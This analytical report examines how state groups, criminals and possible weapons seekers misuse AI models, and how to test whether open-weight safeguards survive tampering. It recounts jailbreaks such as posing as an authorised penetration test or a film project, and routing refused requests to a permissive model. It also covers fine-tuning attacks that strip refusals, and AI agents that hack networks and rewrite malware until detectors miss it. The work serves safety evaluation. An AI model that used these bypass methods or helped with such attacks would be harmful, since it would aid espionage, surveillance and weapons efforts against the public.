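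None of these accounts reports that anyone modified DeepSeek's weights. The attackers could have used the company's ordinary online service, in which case even a log that lists DeepSeek may not show which model produced the responses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, selecting customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. Some requests from the Hong Kong servers could also have gone to Claude, though nobody has shown that they did.

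| Case | Link to a state | Open-weight model | Who changed the weights | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Assessed | Uncensored Llama: assessed. Exact version: inferred | Hobbyists: inferred | Stray text, public remarks, server traces |
| ChatBIT | Confirmed | Llama: confirmed | The researchers: confirmed | Their own paper |
| LameHug | Assessed | Qwen: confirmed | Nobody | Malware sent to victims |
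| Hong Kong servers | Inferred from the targets | DeepSeek: confirmed, with the doubt about forwarding | No reported change | Files on the attackers' servers |
| TeamT5's groups | Assessed | DeepSeek and others: assessed | No reported change | A security firm's tracking |

In no case is it confirmed that a state removed a model's refusals.

### State groups on commercial services

There is far more evidence of state groups using closed commercial models. In late 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group saw Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups use Gemini for research, coding and phishing. APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher and asked for help planning tests against specific American targets. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, although Gemini refused its requests for prohibited hacking tools. A North Korean group looked up job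 roles and salaries at defence companies so its members could pose as recruiters.

Hackers also jailbreak closed models. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from the security company Trend Micro, describes attackers, possibly a known Chinese group, who told Claude Code that their attack on an organisation in Thailand was an authorised test. Working on its own, Claude Code then searched the network, tried several exploits and collected passwords.

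Anthropic gives a more detailed account of a Russian espionage group whose activity fits public reports on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Humans stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

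Russian state media also used Claude for much the same work that CopyCop did with Llama. Anthropic found four people who used it to turn source material into finished articles and broadcast scripts for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Claude's refusals had some effect elsewhere. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

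These groups risk losing their accounts and exposing their plans to an American company. Some went to considerable trouble to get access. People working for Iranian propaganda bodies, for example, used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. They presumably thought the commercial models were good or convenient enough to be worth the risk.

### Whether the skill gap has closed

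Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals, and that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In one case, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a month.

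These cases are strong evidence that one person can now do work that used to take a team, but weaker evidence that individuals have caught up with states in general. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which it describes as atypical, and had no comparison group that attempted the same attacks without AI. It also sees only the part of a state's work that passes through Claude. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their most secret operations off an American company's servers, so Anthropic may be comparing individuals' best work with state operations that are not the states' best.

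Seven months earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported seeing no breakthrough capabilities among state groups. The two findings are compatible, because AI can help a lone hacker catch up without giving an intelligence service anything it lacked. States also have some advantages that no model supplies, such as the decades of accumulated access that RAND includes in its top level.

If sophistication no longer identifies a state, future attacks will be harder to attribute. Analysts often attribute an attack by comparing its malware with earlier samples. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this to become much harder now that a Chinese espionage group has used AI to expand its collection of malware. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, also argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

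### What the companies cannot see

As with criminals, Google and Anthropic mostly see the state groups that use their own services. In a separate study of hackers, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Hackers who only ran an open-weight model on a government server would not appear in it, so the companies' reports would look much the same whether private use by states was rare or common.

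Occasionally a company learns about a privately run model because the person using it also uses the company's service. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. The finished system, including its language model, runs entirely on local machines, so the ban ended Claude's help with the software but did not stop the surveillance. Anthropic doesn't name the local model, which is probably open-weight because the intelligence service is unlikely to have trained its own. Nobody has reported whether the model's refusals had been removed.

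A second user, linked to research institutions including the academy behind ChatBIT, used Claude to build software that ranks targets in an opponent's air defences. At one point, its default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan. The user connected the software to a model on an internal network, which Anthropic could not observe. In a third case, a freelance Russian team was developing attack drones that carried a small language model and could select targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic thinks the team was not part of the state, though team members claimed to have received government funding.

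Anthropic also saw some users of Chinese models by accident, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded their requests to Claude. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Another, who was working with data from a Russian defence agency, used DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with both companies, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

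Researchers outside the companies have depended on the users of these models being careless or open. Dougan talked about his methods, the Chinese academics published theirs, and the attackers in Hong Kong left their logs where Hunt.io could find them. A disciplined agency would do none of these things, and these cases can't be used to estimate how many such agencies run private models.

### What a capable state can do without a released model

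A state with its own AI industry doesn't need to tamper with a foreign company's model. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* reports that China has a complete domestic supply chain for AI, from chips to models. The Chinese government could ask a domestic developer for a copy of a model saved before refusal training, or for one trained to do whatever an agency wants. There is no public evidence of such an arrangement, but the government has enough power over the country's companies to make it plausible.

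States can also benefit when companies copy closed models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million distillation exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. It warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have accused Chinese companies of systematic distillation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The most capable states might also steal a closed model's weights.

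States also don't need AI for much of their hacking. In early 2026, APT28, the group linked to LameHug, exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office. TrendAI reports that the group had registered the infrastructure for the attack about two weeks before the flaw became public. A group that can find or buy such flaws would lose little if an open-weight model refused to help it find them.

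Poorer or more isolated states are less able to build capable models of their own. TrendAI reports that sanctions have left Russia short of advanced chips, which it buys through other countries at high prices, and that there is no public evidence that Russia's best models match leading Western ones. North Korea lacks both the chips and reliable electricity, and TrendAI expects it to depend on servers abroad, Western services and Chinese models. A safeguard that survived tampering could hinder these states, but only if most capable open-weight models had one. If Meta alone had built one into Llama, for example, Dougan could have switched to Qwen.

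The tasks themselves are an even greater obstacle. In the known cases, people used open-weight models to rewrite news, to list the contents of a computer and, in Mali, probably to summarise phone records. A developer can't remove these abilities by filtering the training data without making the model useless to everyone else. Refusal training helps only if the model can detect the purpose of a request, and an operator who runs the model privately can describe that purpose however they like. So even a safeguard that nobody could remove would not prevent most of these uses. It could do more against a state that needs specialised knowledge the developer can leave out, if the state's own scientists can't supply it.

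## People who might seek biological or chemical weapons

Nearly all of AI companies' published safety policies include a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Zhang. Companies filter biology out of training data largely because of individuals and small groups who might want to kill many people but lack a state's scientists. There are very few such people, and they leave less public evidence of how they use AI than hobbyists, criminals or even state hackers do.

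### Looking for a case

A limited search of news coverage and threat reports up to late 2026 found no public case of someone modifying an open-weight model to get help with a biological or chemical weapon.

Extremists use AI. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that tracks extremists online, lists more than 30 public cases. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, 2026).

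The closest known case involved an ordinary chatbot. In November 2025, Indian police broke up an alleged plot to poison large numbers of people with ricin. The main suspect, a doctor from Hyderabad, had two younger accomplices and took direction from a handler in a branch of Islamic State. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment that the doctor used search engines and at least one public AI chatbot to look up materials and suppliers, but had not managed to isolate the poison. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated the first major AI-enabled attack as a future event.

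The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has modified a model to help them seek biological or chemical weapons. As with criminals and states, companies can't see the models that people run privately, and police often say only that a suspect used AI. Suppose 30 people had modified a model for this purpose, and each had a one per cent chance of exposure, meaning that police would catch them and describe the model in public. The chance of no public case would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. If each person's chance of exposure were 20 per cent, the chance of no public case would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows which chance of exposure is closer to the truth.

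Some groups may also not have needed to tamper with a model. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told researcher Antonia Juelich that restrictions on AI models were "manageable rather than prohibitive", according to ADF Magazine. They described claiming to need the information for a film, or opening another account after a suspension. Some said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remains conventional, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

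### Who has tried before

Past plots are too few and too varied to give a reliable profile. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, which is less than one a year worldwide. None caused mass casualties, mostly because the people involved produced crude material. The count excludes plots involving other poisons or diseases, and undiscovered plots.

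Attackers have ranged from one person to a large organisation. The FBI concluded that a single American government scientist, Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, discusses the Rajneeshee cult, which contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent tens of millions of dollars on sarin, far more than most terrorists could afford. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, writes that terrorist groups have so far failed to create such weapons. That claim doesn't hold for Aum, but it fits most of the record.

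Education varies just as much. Zhang takes three categories from Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons programmes. Novices have a general education but no relevant expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience with weapons, and experts have both. Ivins was an expert. The Hyderabad doctor is harder to place, because a medical degree doesn't cover how to make poisons. The European Leadership Network describes a 2018 ricin plot in Cologne by people with no prior expertise.

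Ouagrham-Gormley identified tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down, as a constraint on even well-organised programmes. Persistence is therefore important, but there is little good evidence about how long plotters keep trying after a failure. Most extremists probably never try at all. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Biological weapons don't meet most of that description, although uncensored models do.

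### What models add on written tasks

Few plotters are available to study, so researchers have tested ordinary volunteers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, which the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others ran with 57 novices. Some participants could use leading closed models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the others had only web search.

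Ten volunteers without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between working with models and without them. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding or planning task, either with models or without. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with web search (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. Multiplying the web-search group's odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent, which is close to the reported figure.

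Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, experts 22.2 per cent and novices without models 5.1 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model can replace an expert who has time and equipment.

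The trial also suggests that people need skill to use a model well. On most tests, the best model alone outscored the novices it was helping. Novices who said they were completely sure of an answer were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for equally confident novices without models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring could lead to more errors, however, if modifying a model had made its answers less reliable.

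On one of the eight sets of tasks, models made no clear difference. Participants in both groups received the key scientific paper for a virology problem, and scored 53.4 per cent with models and 58.2 per cent without. The researchers suspect this is because participants did not have to find the paper themselves, and finding papers is one of the things models are good at. This fits the earlier point that a person who can find a dangerous passage can also read it, although a missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret.

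Refusals generally didn't seem to matter much. Among participants with models, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, even though nobody had removed them. This is weaker evidence than participants reporting that it was easy, but a similar novice in 2025 would probably have gained little from an uncensored model on these tasks. Anthropic has since put stronger restrictions on biology in its newest models. If other companies do the same, uncensored open-weight models will become more valuable to people whose requests closed models refuse.

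### What happened in a laboratory

Written tasks can't show whether someone can handle laboratory equipment, notice that a step has failed or keep an experiment going for weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete a set of tasks. Together, the tasks model how a scientist produces a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

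Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the web group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

People with models did better on the intermediate results. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of people without models, and they finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is less persuasive than a planned one.

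In one task, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but got them right no more often, because the models often gave wrong answers about the specific materials required. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models had helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

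These results could overstate or understate the help a plotter would get. A plotter wouldn't have a well-stocked laboratory and would have to work in secret. But a determined one could work for longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and use a better model. Even in the trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, so a plotter may not persist either.

The laboratory trial's biggest limitation now is the age of its models. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 with their safety filters off, and AI has improved greatly since. Open-weight models were already close behind closed ones. Zhang cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. So although the trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests don't translate directly into practical success,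 it is poor evidence of what a novice could do with today's best open-weight model.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is a rare account of people using a model for dangerous biology outside a trial. All five cases involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, although The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots".

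In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer responded to refusals by having the software send sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

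In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company thinks the help was mostly clerical. In the third, a customer of a different reseller used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The filter allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

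The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can be used as medicines or poisons. Claude's filters let most of this work through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to screen scientists' research on new compounds. One of the scientists asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about what the substances were.

Anthropic's report does not describe any of these people modifying an open-weight model. Unlike the novices in the trials, they already had expertise, and some probably had laboratories and dangerous samples. The cases show that some experts want help from AI badly enough to evade a company's controls. They reveal much less about terrorists, and Anthropic says they are not evidence that a biological attack is imminent. A separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts,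 most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Biology and AI are separate skills

Before uncensored models were easy to download, someone who wanted a model's help with a weapon might have needed to know enough biology or chemistry to ask useful questions and judge the answers, and enough about AI to remove the model's refusals. Zhang scores these skills separately. A person may have either skill without the other. A skilled virologist, for example, may never have run a model at home.

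Nobody has counted the people who both know enough biology to benefit from a model's help and can remove its refusals, but they are probably few compared with those who have only one of these skills. The smaller the overlap, the more difference a published uncensored model makes. Suppose 10,000 people know enough biology, and 2 per cent of them (200 people) can remove refusals. Once somebody publishes an uncensored version, all 10,000 can use it, 50 times as many as before. If an easy tool such as Heretic has already raised the share who can remove refusals to 50 per cent, publication only doubles the number.

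These figures are invented, and hardly any of the 10,000 people would want to hurt anyone. But the same multiplication applies to the few who would, if they are no more skilled with AI than the rest.

On Zhang's scale, a published uncensored model lowers the AI skill needed from tier 4 to tier 2, or to tier 1 if somebody else hosts it. The model will also probably refuse few requests. Tech Against Terrorism tested models with almost 2,500 prompts based on terrorist activity, and models whose safeguards had been removed complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). Across 27 leading models, about a third of responses gave a would-be attacker usable help.

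A group can also divide the two skills among its members or buy one. The scientists in Anthropic's first case didn't need to know how to get around Claude's refusals because the platform's developer had done it for them. Boko Haram has specialised teams that know how to get what they want from chatbots. A wealthy sect like Aum could presumably hire a machine learning engineer, though each additional person increases the risk that somebody will reveal the plan.

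Someone who uses a published uncensored model still needs the first skill to recognise wrong answers and to do the physical work, at which most of the volunteers in the laboratory failed. Uncensoring a model also doesn't restore knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data. Restoring it takes both skills, the first to choose reliable material and the second to train the model on it.

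## Testing what each tier of attacker can defeat

Removing a safeguard helps an attacker only if the modified model answers requests that the original refused and the answers are good enough to use. A test therefore has to measure both, and the testers need roughly the same means as the attacker in question.

### From a profile to a test

The developer first sets limits on the attackers' skill, money, time, data and equipment. The ranges can come from Zhang's tiers. The developer has to set these limits before the test, because afterwards it can always find some budget at which the safeguard held. Within the limits, testers should be free to choose their methods and use any public tool or coding agent, as real attackers would.

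The testers then measure *harmful compliance*, the share of dangerous requests that the modified model answers, and *remaining capability*, how well it still does on ordinary tests compared with the original. The second measurement is needed because an attack can make a model comply but leave it a poor assistant for any purpose. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report such a result for one of Alibaba's Qwen models with 8 billion parameters. When they looked only for the most harmful-sounding answers, one attack cut the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 59 to 18 per cent.

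The pass mark also has to be fixed in advance. It should apply to the testers' best attempt rather than their average, since a single published success is enough to defeat the safeguards.

A small test with real hobbyists gives only weak evidence that a safeguard will hold against others like them. If 20 hobbyists try to remove it and all fail, the true success rate among such people could still be about 14 per cent, because at that rate all 20 would fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the 1,055 known producers of uncensored models were all like the testers, nearly 150 of them might succeed. Ruling out a success rate above one per cent would take about 300 failures with no successes. It is cheaper to use a few testers who have somewhat more skill or money than attackers in the tier, and to treat the difference as a safety margin.

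### Two specifications

The hobbyist below is the invented one from the earlier scoring example. The expert team is based on a profile OpenAI used in 2025, but its headcount, deadline and exact budget are invented. The pass marks are also illustrative.

| | Hobbyist | Funded expert team |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | One person who can program and has modified models at home, with no special knowledge of weapons or hacking | Six engineers who have trained large models and four specialists in the harmful subject |
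| Money | $400 for rented processors | $2 million for computing, with salaries on top |
| Time | Three weeks of evenings, about 60 hours | Six months, full-time |
| Data | Whatever the public can download without registering | Also restricted collections and material the specialists prepare |
| Equipment | A home computer, rented processors, public tools and coding agents | A rented cluster and the team's own training software |
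| Harmful compliance | Share of a fixed set of dangerous requests answered | The same |
| Remaining capability | Score on a general test and on harmless questions close to the dangerous subject | The same, plus practical problems marked by experts |
| Refusals fail if | The model answers over half of the requests and keeps at least 90 per cent of its general score | The same |
| Filtering fails if | The model regains over half of the knowledge that filtering removed | The same, or it reaches the experts' level on the practical problems |

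To measure what filtering removed, a developer needs to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered version. Training a second large model just for this would be very expensive, so the developer might have to use a smaller pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered.

The money limit makes more difference than the other rows suggest. The longest attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models took 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, that costs $136, so the hobbyist could afford only two such attacks. Trying 40 different settings at full length would cost $5,440, which is far beyond the hobbyist's budget but about a quarter of one per cent of the team's, so the team can afford many failed attempts before one works.

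### Attackers with little skill

*TamperBench* is the broadest published test of refusals. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result from the settings that lowered the model's general score by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers were compliant, specific and convincing.

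Every model failed, and the worst result for each was above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with. Even fine-tuning on harmless material made the models more harmful.

The researchers set no limit on skill, so this isn't strictly a test of hobbyists. But the methods are public, and the free program searches for good settings by itself, the part that used to need experience. A capable hobbyist would probably get similar results on small models. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple methods raised the success rate of attacks on specially protected models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

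Some defences helped a little. One, TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected version. Few developers would release a model whose score had dropped that much.

### Attackers who can fine-tune

The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models still have the strongest result against fine-tuning, having withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in about ten earlier studies and found that it used more steps and examples than any of them.

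Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also used a second version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. One attack on the filtered models' internal activity raised their scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the second, so it probably made the models better at guessing rather than teaching them biology.

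This test gave the attacker more help with data than the hobbyist's specification allows. The attack used a collection of scientific papers that people must register to download, whereas a hobbyist would have to find and judge suitable material alone. The tuning was more limited. The researchers ran the attack four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using adapters, but apparently always with the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They also tried adding ordinary text to the training material, which made no difference. The result is good evidence about a competent person who makes one long attempt, but weaker evidence about a team with the resources to try many settings.

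The result also comes from fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached about 50 per cent on the original biology test. Casper and colleagues note that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering.

### A funded expert team

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of a well-resourced attacker before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on the harmful subject and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. This profile covers four of the five limits but gives no deadline. The researchers played the attacker using OpenAI's training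 methods, which were probably better than almost any outsider's at the time.

They removed almost all refusals with little loss of general ability, so refusal training offered no real protection against such a team. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The biology results were mixed. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. The modified model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Compared with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to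 five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

The hacking version hardly improved, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Most of the original's failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed a task without hints.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" danger level, which for biology means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat. That was a reasonable reading for 2025, but the test had gaps. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try giving the model back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, an obvious step for an expert team. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with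 those.

The test was also discouraging for filtering, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filter was much stricter, and its strongest version removed more than 8 per cent of all training documents. Readers can therefore tell very little about how long the safeguard will last if a developer reports only that it "filtered" the data.

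### What METR could check

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method of OpenAI's test and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR counts eight. METR considers five of the urgent ones done and the sixth partly done.

One urgent request was for OpenAI to state its assumptions about the computing, expertise and data available to attackers with *few* resources. METR counts the published profile as an adequate answer. But that profile describes an attacker with perhaps millions of dollars, so readers can't learn from it what OpenAI expected of a hobbyist. Less capable attackers are presumably less dangerous at first, though much more numerous.

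OpenAI partly met the request for clear criteria for the "High" level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it set them. Outsiders can see the modified model's scores but can't tell how close they came to the thresholds.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the research at OpenAI's request. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. No one asked METR about attackers with more resources than the profile allows. As an example of a case outside the test, METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result,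 which others then modify further.

### Attackers who cannot check the answers

*Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals and describes a false-answer defence that plants mistakes in critical details of the answers they then get. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related approach, adding false biology documents to their training data, but it did not help and often raised the models' scores.

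Russinovich tested the defence on eight models with dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. Seven met the standard he had set in advance. After an attack on those seven, between 51 and 90 per cent of the answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, did most of the judging.

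How much this helps depends on what the attacker can check. Repeated sampling recovered a fully usable procedure for two of 24 requests on the best-protected model and 15 of 24 on another. An attacker who could check every critical detail would have succeeded on about 42 per cent of requests to the best-protected model. A separate source of hazardous information weakened the defence further, cutting the share of flawed answers from 83 to 30 per cent. The defence is therefore aimed at people who know little about the subject, such as most of the novices in the biology trials, and gives much less protection against a team with its own specialists.

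The false answers could also reach people who never tampered with a model. A producer who counts refusals would think the edit had worked and publish the model, and everyone who downloaded it would get false answers. This would be useful if the person were planning an attack, but dangerous if they had an innocent question. A wrong answer can also be more hazardous than the right one. In an audit, 6.9 per cent of the protected models' answers potentially increased the hazard, compared with 1.3 per cent of the unprotected models' own wrong answers. The defence has no effect on someone who gets past the refusals with a prompt, and it fails if the developer has ever published an unprotected copy.

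### Moonshot's less capable hacker

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the measured effect, which is rare for a safeguard on a leading open-weight model. The model scored 81 per cent on hacking tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for the version without the safeguard, so it failed twice as often (19 per cent of tasks instead of 9.5). This doubling may overstate the protection, because an attacker can often try again or choose another target. In relative terms, the score fell by 10.5 per cent. For comparison, *TamperBench* treats a loss of up to 10 per cent on its general test as leaving a model's abilities largely intact.

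The loss is small compared with the new model's lead over its predecessor. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the earlier model's score as 33 per cent. NIST, the American standards agency, reports a similar score, 32 per cent, for Kimi K3 on the ExploitBench test, though Moonshot may have used a different test.

Both of Moonshot's scores are for untampered models, so they show what the company removed but not how hard it is to restore. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is a launch announcement rather than a technical report. He also thinks the model shares its foundation with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If he is right, Moonshot probably left in place whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking, and an attacker might be able to restore much of the lost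 ability with modest fine-tuning. Outsiders with the weights, which Moonshot promised to publish by 4 November, could test this by giving one group the hobbyist's budget and another the expert team's, then measuring how much of the missing 9.5 points each recovered.

### How tests mislead

The easiest way to make a defence look effective in a model card is to test it against a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this with a defence called Booster. Against a deliberately weakened attack, Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every version they tried. Booster may still be useful against people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but a developer would have to describe it as a defence against accidents.

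*Untuned attacks* cause a similar error. If testers try one group of settings and the model still refuses, the safeguard may be strong or the settings may have been bad. Russinovich therefore required each attack to remove the refusals and expose harmful answers before he measured anything else. When an attack failed, he searched for a stronger one instead of crediting the defence. That rule suits his defence, which is designed on the assumption that the attack will succeed. A developer testing refusals could still apply part of it by first showing that the same attack works on an unprotected copy.

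Testers who use only one attack method will miss weaknesses that other methods would expose. The attack that was usually strongest in *TamperBench* was the strongest for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who relied on it would have understated the danger for the other seven. Testers should also combine methods, since fine-tuning together with a relevant passage in the prompt defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

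The scoring can also mislead, because *TamperBench* uses a published method that rewards convincing answers whether or not they are true. Russinovich applied the same method to his models after attacking them. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the protected models scored within 0.18 of the unprotected ones, even though the protected models' answers were wrong far more often. *TamperBench* would therefore rate his defence as a failure. The scoring method can also make a model without such a defence look more dangerous than it is. About 45 per cent of the smaller gpt-oss model's answers were fatally flawed once its refusals were gone.

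### Few developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, limited to one per organisation. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported any tampering tests. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Reports for the image and video models that people often use for deepfakes did not mention tampering tests either.

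Developers that publish no test results may still have run tests, and some may have improved since. But a company has little to gain from publishing. Bad results draw criticism, good ones lead others to try to disprove them, and a competitor that publishes nothing avoids both. Casper and colleagues also warn that, without common standards, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on a particular test.

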